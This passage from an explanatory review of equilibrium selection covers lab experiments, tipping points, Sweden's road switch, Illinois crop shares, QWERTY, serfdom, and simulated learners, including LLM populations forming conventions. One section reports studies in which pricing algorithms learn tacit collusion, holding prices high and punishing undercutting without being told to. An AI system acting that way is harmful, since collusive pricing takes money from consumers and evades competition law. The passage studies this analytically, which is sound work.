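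Mäs and Nax may have found no clusters because their subjects did not know one another's payoffs or the shape of the network, which would have made deviating a poor way to send a signal. Lim and Neary also argue that their design was better at detecting an effect of cost because it produced many more payoff levels. The disagreement about costly mistakes is therefore unresolved, but it probably reflects what people know about each other as well as how they choose.

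Deliberate deviations could change which equilibrium a population selects. All stag hunters prefer all-stag, so if they behaved like Lim and Neary's subjects, they would deviate more often at all-hare. Rates of 2 and 16 percent differ by more than the asymmetry that Bergin and Lipman showed is enough to select all-stag. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, another laboratory study, also casts doubt on whether noise favours risk dominance. Its experienced subjects reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was not risk dominant, and their reactions to deviations did not push them towards the safer one.

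The overall frequency of deviations also matters. By Kreindler and Young's method, a large population leaves all-stag quickly when the deviation rate is above roughly 6 percent, and the average rates in the two experiments were 4 and 8 percent. In Lim and Neary's sessions, populations moved between basins of attraction 5 to 27 times in 200 periods. One reason is that their game also had an equilibrium in which each group played its own favourite action, and with groups of 11 and 9, three deviations were enough to end it.

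Some deviations may come from imprecise thinking about the game rather than from experimenting or signalling. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, attribute nearly half of the variability in their subjects' behaviour to such imprecision. Subjects coordinated more often when the experimenters drew the payoffs from a narrower range, as one would expect if people use their limited attention efficiently. Mistake rates measured with one set of games may therefore not apply to another.

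### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

A population can leave a convention through the mistakes and protests of scattered individuals, or because a group refuses to follow it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large such a group must be to change the convention.

Experimenters recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if not. Nobody knew the size of the group or saw anyone's choices except their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced people who always used a different name, whatever their partners did.

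In the five groups where this committed minority was below 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25 and 31 percent, most of the others adopted the name, and in some groups all of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had one more person than the minority that failed.

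Centola and colleagues propose that people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent encounters, and they estimate that subjects remembered about 12 of these. With a committed minority of 21 percent, few people will by chance have met the new name in at least half of their last 12 encounters. By a rough calculation for a large population, about 2 percent of the people outside the minority use it at any time, and it spreads no further. With a minority of 25 percent, about 3 percent of the others switch at first. Their choices expose more people to the new name, so more switch, until almost everyone has. The tipping point is about 24 percent by this calculation and 24.3 percent in Centola and colleagues' simulations.

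Ten groups are a small sample, and Centola and colleagues do not expect the tipping point to be 25 percent everywhere. Longer memories raise it, and people outside the laboratory may be emotionally attached to a convention. In the researchers' simulations, a bias towards the old name raised the tipping point only slightly.

The two names also paid the same, whereas stag and hare have different payoffs. If hunters also remember their last 12 partners and choose stag when at least eight of them hunted it, as the threshold of 0.6 requires, a committed group of stag hunters would need to make up about 38 percent of the population to end a hare convention. A group committed to hare would need to make up only about 14 percent to end a stag convention.

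## Historical and field cases

The groups in the naming experiment had at most 30 members, and their conventions lasted one session. Conventions in whole societies can last for centuries, and a few ended on a known date.

### Sweden changes sides

At five in the morning on Sunday, 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right. Both conventions are equilibria of the driving game, in which each driver does best to use the side that more than half of the others use. Sweden had two million vehicles, and independent mistakes by their drivers would never have put half of them on the right.

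Sweden had some reason to prefer driving on the right, because the rest of mainland Europe already did. According to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, about 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and planners expected 15 to 20 million by 1970. Accidents involving foreign cars in Sweden and Swedish cars abroad were rising faster than the traffic. After the change, only Great Britain, Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and Iceland still drove on the left in the European area. All are on islands, as one would expect if countries respond to the neighbours whose drivers they meet.

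In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament overruled them in 1963 by almost six to one. Officials estimated that switching to the right would have cost 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959, and by 1967 the figure was over 600 million.

The government had to make every driver expect all the others to switch from the left side of the road to the right at the same moment. It gave more than three years' notice. Workers put up the new signs in advance and covered them, and painted the new road markings in white while drivers still followed the old yellow ones. Traffic stopped in most of the country for five hours before the change, and nearly 150,000 volunteers then helped pedestrians at crossings. Planners did not let drivers practise beforehand because, in simulations, people who tried driving on the right and then went back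 to the left made more errors.

In a later survey, the average Swedish driver admitted to slipping back into left-hand habits at least once. The new convention lasted despite these mistakes because almost everyone else was keeping right at the time. Fatal accidents in the first two months were well below average for the season, and Popular Science gives 1,077 road deaths for 1967 against 1,313 in 1965, though lower speed limits probably account for some of the difference. Nearly two months after the change, 57 percent of Swedes supported it and 20 percent opposed it.

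The case bears on theories in which shared expectations select the equilibrium, such as those of Schelling and Lewis. Two million vehicles changed sides without much trouble, although Hodgson had argued that an agreement to keep to one side gives rational drivers no independent reason to do so. Swedish law also required the change, so the case does not show that an announcement alone would have been enough.

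### Crop shares in Illinois

Under a crop-share contract, a landowner lets a farm to a tenant in return for part of the harvest. Nobody plans which share becomes customary in a district, but once one does, people come to regard it as fair, and each landowner has a reason to offer what the neighbours offer. Many different shares could therefore be equilibria.

Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analysed 935 crop-sharing contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. More than 90 percent gave the tenant either half or two thirds of the crop. In northern Illinois, 95 percent of contracts gave the tenant half. In the south, 54 percent gave two thirds, 31 percent gave three fifths and 14 percent gave half.

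Soil explains part of the pattern. Southern land is poorer on average, so tenants there need a larger share to earn the same income. But the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and landlords use the same share on both. Southern tenants also tend to get more than northern tenants on land of equal quality, although wages are lower in the south.

Landlords could make up the difference through other terms, but they rarely do. Of the 757 contracts that split the corn evenly, 717 also split the cost of fertiliser evenly. Young and Burke's companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, finds that tenants on better land earn much more, because a fixed share lets them keep part of what would otherwise be rent.

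Young and Burke explain the pattern with a model of landlords who renew their contracts from time to time by logit choice. A landlord values income and also gains γ for every neighbour who uses the same share. (The full model adds a preference for simple fractions.) The game has a potential equal to the total income of all landlords plus γ times the number of neighbouring pairs that agree.

In their example, a farm yields $85 on good soil, $70 on medium soil and $60 on poor soil, and a tenant can earn $32 elsewhere. Shares come in steps of 10 percent. If γ is zero, tenants get 40 percent on good soil, 50 percent on medium soil and 60 percent on poor soil. Suppose a landlord with good soil has eight neighbours who all give 50 percent. Cutting the tenant's share to 40 percent would earn the landlord another $8.50 but depart from what all eight neighbours give. If γ exceeds about $1.06, the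 landlord does better by following the custom.

The same model explains why Illinois has two customs. In the example, the north has good and medium soil and the south has medium and poor soil. A single custom would have to give tenants at least 60 percent, since those on poor soil would leave if they got only half of $60. If the north uses 50 percent, its landlords earn $7.75 more per farm on average. For a square of 10,000 farms, that gain is $77,500, while only about 300 pairs of neighbours, all along the border, follow different customs. The two customs would merge only if γ reached about $260.

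The predicted map, with uniform districts and abrupt borders, closely resembles the pattern in Illinois. This resemblance supports the theories in which people respond mainly to their neighbours, but the test is weak. The survey located farms only by county, so Young and Burke could not estimate how strongly landlords copy their neighbours. Allen and Lueck argued in 2009 that coarse shares are an efficient way to motivate tenants who supply several inputs. That could explain why landlords use so few fractions, but it does not by itself explain why they use different ones on similar soil in the north and south.

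### The QWERTY keyboard

Typists want to learn the keyboard that employers own, and employers want to buy the keyboard that typists know. If everyone uses QWERTY, nobody gains by changing alone, and the same would be true if everyone used the layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the market had settled on QWERTY even though it was the worse of two keyboard layouts. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, had arranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington began to manufacture it in the 1870s. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors soon offered other layouts. One of these had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words.

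Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Retraining typists cost more than rearranging the keys on new machines, so manufacturers adapted to the typists, and by the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard.

David compares this process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds one red and one white ball, and after each draw someone adds another ball of the colour drawn. To represent the advantage of a popular keyboard, let the chance of drawing a colour be proportional to the square of the number of its balls. Red and white are equally likely on the first draw. If it is red, the chance of red is 4/5 on the second draw and, if red comes up again, 9/10 on the third. After a single red draw, there is a 54 percent chance that white will never come up again. One colour is certain to take over in the end, but nobody can know in advance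 which one.

Early events therefore decide the outcome for good, whereas under stochastic stability rare mistakes eventually undo them.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. In three ergonomic studies they cite, average typing speed was only 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent higher on Dvorak. Much of the case for Dvorak rested on a test by the US Navy in the 1940s, when Dvorak himself was a naval officer. The reported gain in output was about 74 percent, but the US government tried the keyboard again in 1956 and decided to stay with QWERTY (Library of Congress 2023).

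Critics of the Navy test, in a post archived on Yarchive, object that its two groups of typists were not comparable. The testers also measured the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY group's speed over the first four and last four days. Typists improve during their first four days, so the averaging made the QWERTY group's progress look smaller.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, question whether the QWERTY layout was an accident. On an early Remington, adjacent typebars were likely to jam if the typist struck them in succession. A typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would do this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY may therefore have been the better keyboard when the market adopted it. Modern keyboards have no typebars, so this does not show whether QWERTY is still better.

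Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the claim that the past influences the present, which few people would deny, from the claim that it traps people in choices that no longer suit them. People in the QWERTY dispute often confuse the two. The evidence for a serious trap is thin, but the first claim is enough to make QWERTY a case of equilibrium selection, because the rival options need not differ in quality. Driving on the left, for example, need not be better or worse than driving on the right.

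Today the keyboard is also a poor example of a coordination problem. David noted that the Apple IIc could change to Dvorak at the flick of a switch, so people who type on their own machines can change without waiting for anyone else. If few do, it is probably because relearning takes effort and the gain is small.

### Conventions that favour one class

Drivers mostly want the same convention as one another, as do typists, but landlords and tenants may prefer different ones. When they do, the people who challenge a convention are usually those who fare badly under it. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) built this into a model of learning with rare mistakes.

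Suppose landlords and tenants can propose an equal contract, which pays 3 to each side, or an unequal one, which pays the landlord 4 and the tenant 1. If they propose different contracts, both get nothing. Agreeing on either contract is a strict equilibrium. The equal contract has the higher total payoff and is risk dominant, since the product of its payoffs (3 × 3) is larger than that of the unequal one (4 × 1).

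When the unequal contract is customary, tenants switch to the equal one if more than 1/4 of landlords offer it, and landlords switch if more than 4/7 of tenants demand it. When the equal contract is customary, tenants accept the unequal one if more than 3/4 of landlords insist on it, and landlords switch if more than 3/7 of tenants propose it.

If mistakes are equally likely in every direction, the unequal convention usually ends because a few landlords offer better terms by accident. Hwang and colleagues find this implausible as history. They assume instead that people who depart from a convention tend to do so in favour of the contract that would benefit their own class. In the extreme case, tenants deviate only from the unequal contract and landlords only from the equal one. With ten landlords, these are the smallest numbers of deviations that end each convention:

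| Who deviates | Tenants | To end the unequal convention | To end the equal convention | Convention that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 10 | 3 landlords | 5 tenants | Equal |
| Anyone | 20 | 3 landlords | 8 landlords | Equal |
| Only those who would benefit | 10 | 6 tenants | 8 landlords | Equal |
| Only those who would benefit | 20 | 12 tenants | 8 landlords | Unequal |

In the last row, the unequal convention is stochastically stable although it is inefficient and risk dominated. The tenants are at a disadvantage because there are more of them. Each person decides independently, and 12 of 20 people are less likely to deviate at once than 8 of 10.

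The result can hold even if people sometimes act against their class's interest. Suppose they do so with probability *e* to the power ι, and deviate in their class's favour with probability *e*. With these payoffs, the unequal contract lasts in large populations if ι is above 3 and there are more than 1.31 tenants for every landlord.

These conclusions reverse that of Young (1996), whose *Social Coordination and Social Change* showed that undirected mistakes favour conventions that are efficient and leave no class very dissatisfied. In Young's example, a married couple either owns property jointly, which pays each 3, or gives it all to one spouse, who gets 5 while the other gets 1. Deviations by a quarter of one sex can end sole ownership, but ending joint ownership takes three eighths.

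Laboratory evidence gives the newer assumption some support, since Lim and Neary's subjects deviated far more often from the convention they liked less.

### The end of English serfdom

English serfs, or villeins, owed their lords labour as well as payments such as a fee when a daughter married. Between about 1350 and 1450, leases with fixed cash rents replaced this system, although no law abolished it. In the model, serfdom is the unequal contract and the lease is the equal one.

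The plague of 1349 killed up to half the people in some areas. If the number of tenants in the table falls from 20 to 10, ending the unequal convention takes 6 refusals instead of 12, and the equal convention becomes the one that lasts. Villeins did refuse more often after the plague. Hwang and colleagues cite records from the manor of Holywell-cum-Needingworth that list 21 individual refusals to work between 1288 and 1339, and 191 between 1353 and 1403.

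Economists have a simpler explanation, that labour became scarce and lords had to compete for it. Hwang and colleagues reply that serfdom declined a full generation after the plague, largely while real wages were falling, and at very different speeds in different places. But the plague changed payoffs as well as the number of people, so both explanations predict that serfdom would weaken. The villeins also organised strikes and joined the revolt of 1381, whereas people in the model deviate independently. The record shows that those who stood to gain drove the change, which is evidence against the idea that undirected mistakes caused it, but the record does not isolate the effect of group size.

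### Limits of the historical evidence

Researchers rarely know the payoffs in such cases. The Illinois survey is unusual because it has an independent measure of soil quality, but even there nobody measured what landlords gain by conforming. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the plague probably made the leasehold convention risk dominant, but they have no figures for what lords and villeins earned under each convention, and they leave precise tests to later work.

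Historical cases don't show what would have happened if players had reached a different equilibrium. No country has used Dvorak keyboards for a century, so estimates of QWERTY's disadvantage rest on short training experiments. Claims about stochastic stability are also hard to test, because they concern many transitions between equilibria, and a single transition such as England's abandonment of serfdom provides little evidence about them.

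Authors also choose their cases knowing the outcomes. In *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017) consider failed challenges to a convention more typical, but successful ones leave more of a trace. In the seventeenth century, for example, Quakers addressed everyone as "thou", whatever their rank, to protest against the respectful "you", but few others followed them. English speakers eventually dropped the distinction of rank by using "you" for everybody instead.

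A flexible model makes this problem worse. Hwang and colleagues attribute the persistence of racial segregation in the American South partly to the large number of Black residents and their low rate of protest, and its collapse partly to migration and growing protest. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could have used the model alone to predict in 1950 whether segregation would last. They would also have needed to estimate, before the protests began, how many people had to defy segregation before others changed their behaviour.

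## Simulated learners

Unlike historians, researchers who use computer programs as players set the payoffs and know the learning rule exactly, so they can show how much the rule alone affects which equilibrium players reach.

### Policy gradient in the stag hunt

A policy gives the probability of each action. A policy-gradient learner repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its average payoff fastest. It usually does this by changing a number θ that sets the probability of stag, *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which keeps *p* between 0 and 1.

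In the running example, a hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability *q* earns 5*pq* + 3(1 − *p*) on average. The slope of this payoff with respect to θ is

*p*(1 − *p*)(5*q* − 3),

so the learner moves towards stag when *q* is above 0.6 and towards hare when it is below. The threshold is the same as under the replicator dynamic, but *p* changes more slowly when a hunter is nearly certain of either action. If all pairs of starting probabilities are equally likely, two such learners reach all-stag from about 38 percent of them, by numerical integration, compared with 35.5 percent under the replicator dynamic.

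Each learner here treats its partner as fixed, although the partner is learning too. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that take their partner's learning into account. They use Meta-MAPG, a method Kim and colleagues developed in 2021 to help learners adapt quickly. It adds two corrections to the policy gradient. One accounts for how a learner's current policy affects its own later learning, and the other for how it affects the partner's.

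The running example shows why the second correction favours stag. The partner's slope is *q*(1 − *q*)(5*p* − 3), which rises with *p*, so a hunter who chooses stag more often gives the partner more reason to do the same. If the hunter looks ahead to one learning step of size α by the partner, the extra term in the hunter's own slope is

25α × *p*²(1 − *p*) × *q*²(1 − *q*)²,

which is always positive. Suppose both hunters choose stag half the time and α is 1. The ordinary slope is −0.125, which points towards hare, but the correction adds 0.195, so both move towards stag. When the two hunters start with equal probabilities, the threshold for reaching all-stag falls from 0.6 to about 0.46.

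Shcherbinin and colleagues ran a stag hunt from a grid of 21 by 21 starting points, one for each combination of the two players' initial probabilities. With ordinary policy gradient, 27.0 percent of the starting points led to all-stag. With both corrections, 42.6 percent did. The corrections turned 72 of the 441 points from failures into successes and none from successes into failures, and the gains lay along the old boundary between the basins. In a separate test with 100 random starts, they switched the corrections on one at a time:

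| What learners allow for | Runs that reached all-stag | Runs that reached cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of future learning | 27% | 8% |
| Their own future learning | 27% | 8% |
| The partner's future learning | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The whole gain in the stag hunt comes from anticipating the partner. Its size depends on the weight the designer gives to the corrections. Raising this weight from zero to five increased the stag basin from 29.8 to 62.8 percent.

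The correction does not vanish at an equilibrium, so the players can settle slightly away from one. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose phasing it out once the players are in the right basin of attraction, and prove that ordinary policy gradient then brings them to the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, phasing it out did not measurably change how often the players succeeded.

The method has worked reliably only in these small games. When neural networks played a cooking game that requires two cooks to work together, the median score was zero for every method. Learners that anticipated their partner had the highest average, but nearly all of that average came from one run out of 25. The proof that the target basin grows assumes that the correction points towards the desired equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both players prefer the equilibrium where both hunt stag, but players who prefer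 different equilibria may push each other in opposite directions.

### Learners that dislike risk

Designers can also change which equilibrium learners reach by changing how the learners evaluate payoffs. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) put two learners in a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid, where they had to collect stag or hare before meeting. Two stag hunters got 4 each, a lone stag hunter got 0 and a hare hunter got 2.

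The threshold in this game is exactly 0.5, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant, and even slight risk aversion favours hare. Learners with little risk aversion settled on stag and earned a combined return of about 60 per episode, while strongly risk-averse learners settled on hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters made one partner deviate at random after training, hare hunters kept most of their earlier return and stag hunters lost a large share of theirs, but the hare hunters did not necessarily end up earning more.

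### Q-learning and grim trigger

Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each situation, or state. After acting, the learner updates its estimate for that action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next state).

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the weight on future payoffs. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability picks one at random to keep learning about the others. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it values the next state by what the learner will actually do there, including its random choices, instead of by the best available action.

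Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, analysed two such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each remembers only whether both players cooperated in the previous round, which leaves four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger (cooperate if both players did so last time, otherwise defect) and its reverse. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0), grim trigger is an equilibrium alongside mutual defection when δ is above 0.5. If players choose at random 10 percent of the time, δ must be above about 0.56.

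Suppose each learner occasionally switches straight to its best response. There are 16 pairs of starting strategies. If both players start with grim trigger, they stay there. In six pairs, only one player starts with grim trigger, and the outcome depends on who switches first, which is equally likely to be either player. The other nine pairs all end in defection. Grim trigger's basin is therefore (1 + 6 × ½)/16 = 1/4.

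Martucci and colleagues then let the learners move their estimates only part of the way to the new values after each long batch of rounds. The equilibria and best responses stay the same, but the size of grim trigger's basin can now be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4. These bounds hold for every learning rate.

The basin changes because gradual learners take different amounts of time to switch strategies. Suppose one player always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each player's best response is to switch to the other's strategy. A player switches only when its estimated value for its current strategy falls below its estimate for the alternative, which happens sooner if the new values differ by more. If the difference is twice as large for the defector, Martucci and colleagues' formula for very slow learning gives a 3/4 chance that both end up playing grim trigger, compared with 1/2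 when players switch immediately. If it is twice as large for the other player, the chance is 1/4.

Slow learning can favour either equilibrium. In one set of simulations, it raised grim trigger's basin of attraction from 0.25 to roughly 0.6. People in experiments cooperated more when grim trigger had a larger basin, but researchers calculated those basins from the payoffs and the chance of another round, which are not enough to determine the basin for the simulated learners. The simulations also gave learners the exact value of each strategy, whereas real learners estimate these values from limited experience. Martucci and colleagues cite earlier work in which the noise in such estimates roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation.

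### Pricing algorithms

Firms that set prices repeatedly also face a game with several equilibria. They can charge the competitive price in every period, or they can keep prices high by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. Economists call the second arrangement collusion, and it does not require the firms to communicate.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that used Q-learning to set prices, with 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs had no instructions to collude and no prior knowledge of the market. They typically settled on prices well above what firms would charge if they competed only once, but somewhat below the monopoly price. Prices were lower with three or four firms than with two, but substantial collusion remained.

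High prices alone do not prove that the programs had learned to collude. In earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory of past actions, which could not have punished anyone, restricted output even more than programs with memory. The programs without memory may have failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the strategies and found that a price cut triggered a temporary punishment and then a gradual return to high prices.

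The programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to settle, though prices began to rise much earlier. If firms changed prices once an hour, 300,000 repetitions would take 34 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue. According to Martucci and colleagues, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2026 that collusion in these simulations requires implausibly long convergence times.

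### A rule that tests and explores

The 2020 simulations showed that simple learners can reach collusive equilibria, but not why they would select them over competitive ones. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, proved a result of this kind for a different learning rule, which works in long blocks of periods:

1. Play. Each player holds a belief about the other players' strategies and plays a slightly noisy best response to it throughout the block, while recording possibly inaccurate signals of what the others do.
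2. Test. At the end of the block, each player may check whether the record is consistent with the belief. Whether a player runs this test is random.
3. Update beliefs. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability *e* to the power *f*(*V*). Here *e* is a small number, *V* is the payoff the player expects under the current belief, and *f* is a function that rises with *V*.
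4. Update strategies. Each player adopts a noisy best response to the belief they now hold.

Players who expect a high payoff therefore explore less. In the stag hunt, suppose *f*(*V*) = *V* and *e* = 0.1. A hunter whose belief passes the test explores with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, at all-stag and 0.1³, or one in 1,000, at all-hare.

One exploration can be enough to end either convention. If a hunter adopts a new belief and changes strategy, the partner's belief may fail its next test, and both can then keep drawing new beliefs until these match their behaviour again, which can happen at any equilibrium. In the tree method, the resistance of leaving an equilibrium is therefore the same whatever the destination. It is 5 for all-stag and 3 for all-hare. The tree that leads to all-stag contains only the arrow out of all-hare, so its total resistance is 3, while the tree that leads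 to all-hare has a total of 5. All-stag is therefore stochastically stable, although all-hare has the larger basin under the usual learning rules.

In Wang and Wu's general theorem, the stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximise the smallest value of *f*(*V*) among the players, because the least satisfied player is the most likely to explore. If exploration did not depend on payoffs, every equilibrium would be equally easy to leave, so the rule would not select among them.

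Giving players different versions of *f* can favour the player who is harder to satisfy. Suppose matching on A pays the first player 1 and the second 2, matching on B pays them 2 and 1, and mismatches pay nothing. If both use their actual payoffs, the smaller payoff is 1 in each match, so the matches tie. If the first player counts every payoff at half its value, the smaller number is 0.5 at A and 1 at B, so the players end up at B, which the first player prefers.

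### When the rule selects collusion

Wang and Wu applied the theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, produce whole units and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they met only once, each would produce 4 units and earn 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, but a firm that raised its output to 4 or 5 while the other stayed at 3 would earn 20 in that period.

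The firms can prevent this by remembering the last two periods. Both produce 3 units unless one has recently departed from the agreed output, in which case both produce 4 for two periods. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so cheating is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.62. Producing 4 units in every period is also an equilibrium, but each firm earns only 16. Wang and Wu's rule selects the equilibrium in which the worse-off firm earns the most, so it cannot select this one when there is an equilibrium in which both earn 18.

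Wang and Wu assume that some combination of outputs pays every firm more than the competitive equilibrium. Firms can sustain that combination with temporary punishments if they are patient, remember enough periods and observe one another's output accurately enough. Wang and Wu show that, under these conditions and with suitable learning parameters, every stochastically stable outcome gives even the worst-off firm more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms have identical costs and equal outputs maximise joint profit, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Longer memory cannot lower the players' smallest expected payoff at the selected outcome, since a strategy can always ignore the additional history.

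This proof shows that the exploration rule can produce collusion without any instruction to maximise joint profit. It does not show that commercial pricing software will collude. Players in Wang and Wu's model must know enough about the market to calculate best responses, and must coordinate when each block starts. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory. The result holds in the limit as exploration becomes vanishingly rare, so firms might wait a very long time for the selected outcome.

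### Conventions among language models

In games where all equilibria have the same payoffs, learners have no payoff-based reason to prefer one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied such a game in populations of 24 copies of one language model. In each interaction, two copies each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost the same number if not.

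The experimenters gave each copy a record of its last five interactions and shuffled the letters each time. They did not tell the copies that they belonged to a larger population, yet all the copies settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Populations of 200 also agreed on a letter, in about as many rounds.

When the list included the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on A, which individual copies already favoured on their first move. A was a focal point, like "heads" in Schelling's coordination problem. But populations also settled on some letters more often than others when copies showed no significant preference on their first move.

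Ashery and colleagues traced this bias by reducing the list to two letters. Copies almost always repeated their choice after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third interaction, however, they responded differently to histories that were identical except for the letters. After two mismatches involving Q and M, a copy of one model chose M 85 percent of the time. When the experimenters swapped the letters in that history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. This small advantage for M grew as more copies matched on it. Testing only the first moves of single copies would not have revealed the bias.

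The bias also affected how hard it was to overturn a convention. After a population had settled on one letter, the experimenters added copies that always used the other. Displacing a letter that the population tended to favour took a larger committed group than displacing its rival. In Centola and colleagues' experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent, but there is little reason to expect the same figure when one option has a hidden advantage.

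### How far the results apply to people

Ashery and colleagues do not treat their models as substitutes for human participants. Their study is a reason to check whether a human group's choice reflects preferences that appear only after several interactions.

The simulations with policy gradient, SARSA and Q-learning are a better guide to what is possible than to how often people will reach each equilibrium. The percentages depend on the learning and exploration rates that researchers chose, and nobody has shown that people learn with the same values. Laboratory subjects also usually play fewer than 100 periods and often settle within ten, while the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands.

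Some human evidence supports the idea that anticipating a partner's learning favours stag. Clark and Sefton's subjects were more likely to start by hunting stag when they would keep the same partner, whose later choices they could hope to influence. This agrees with the direction of the correction in Meta-MAPG, although the subjects may have chosen stag through ordinary reasoning about the future rather than gradual learning.
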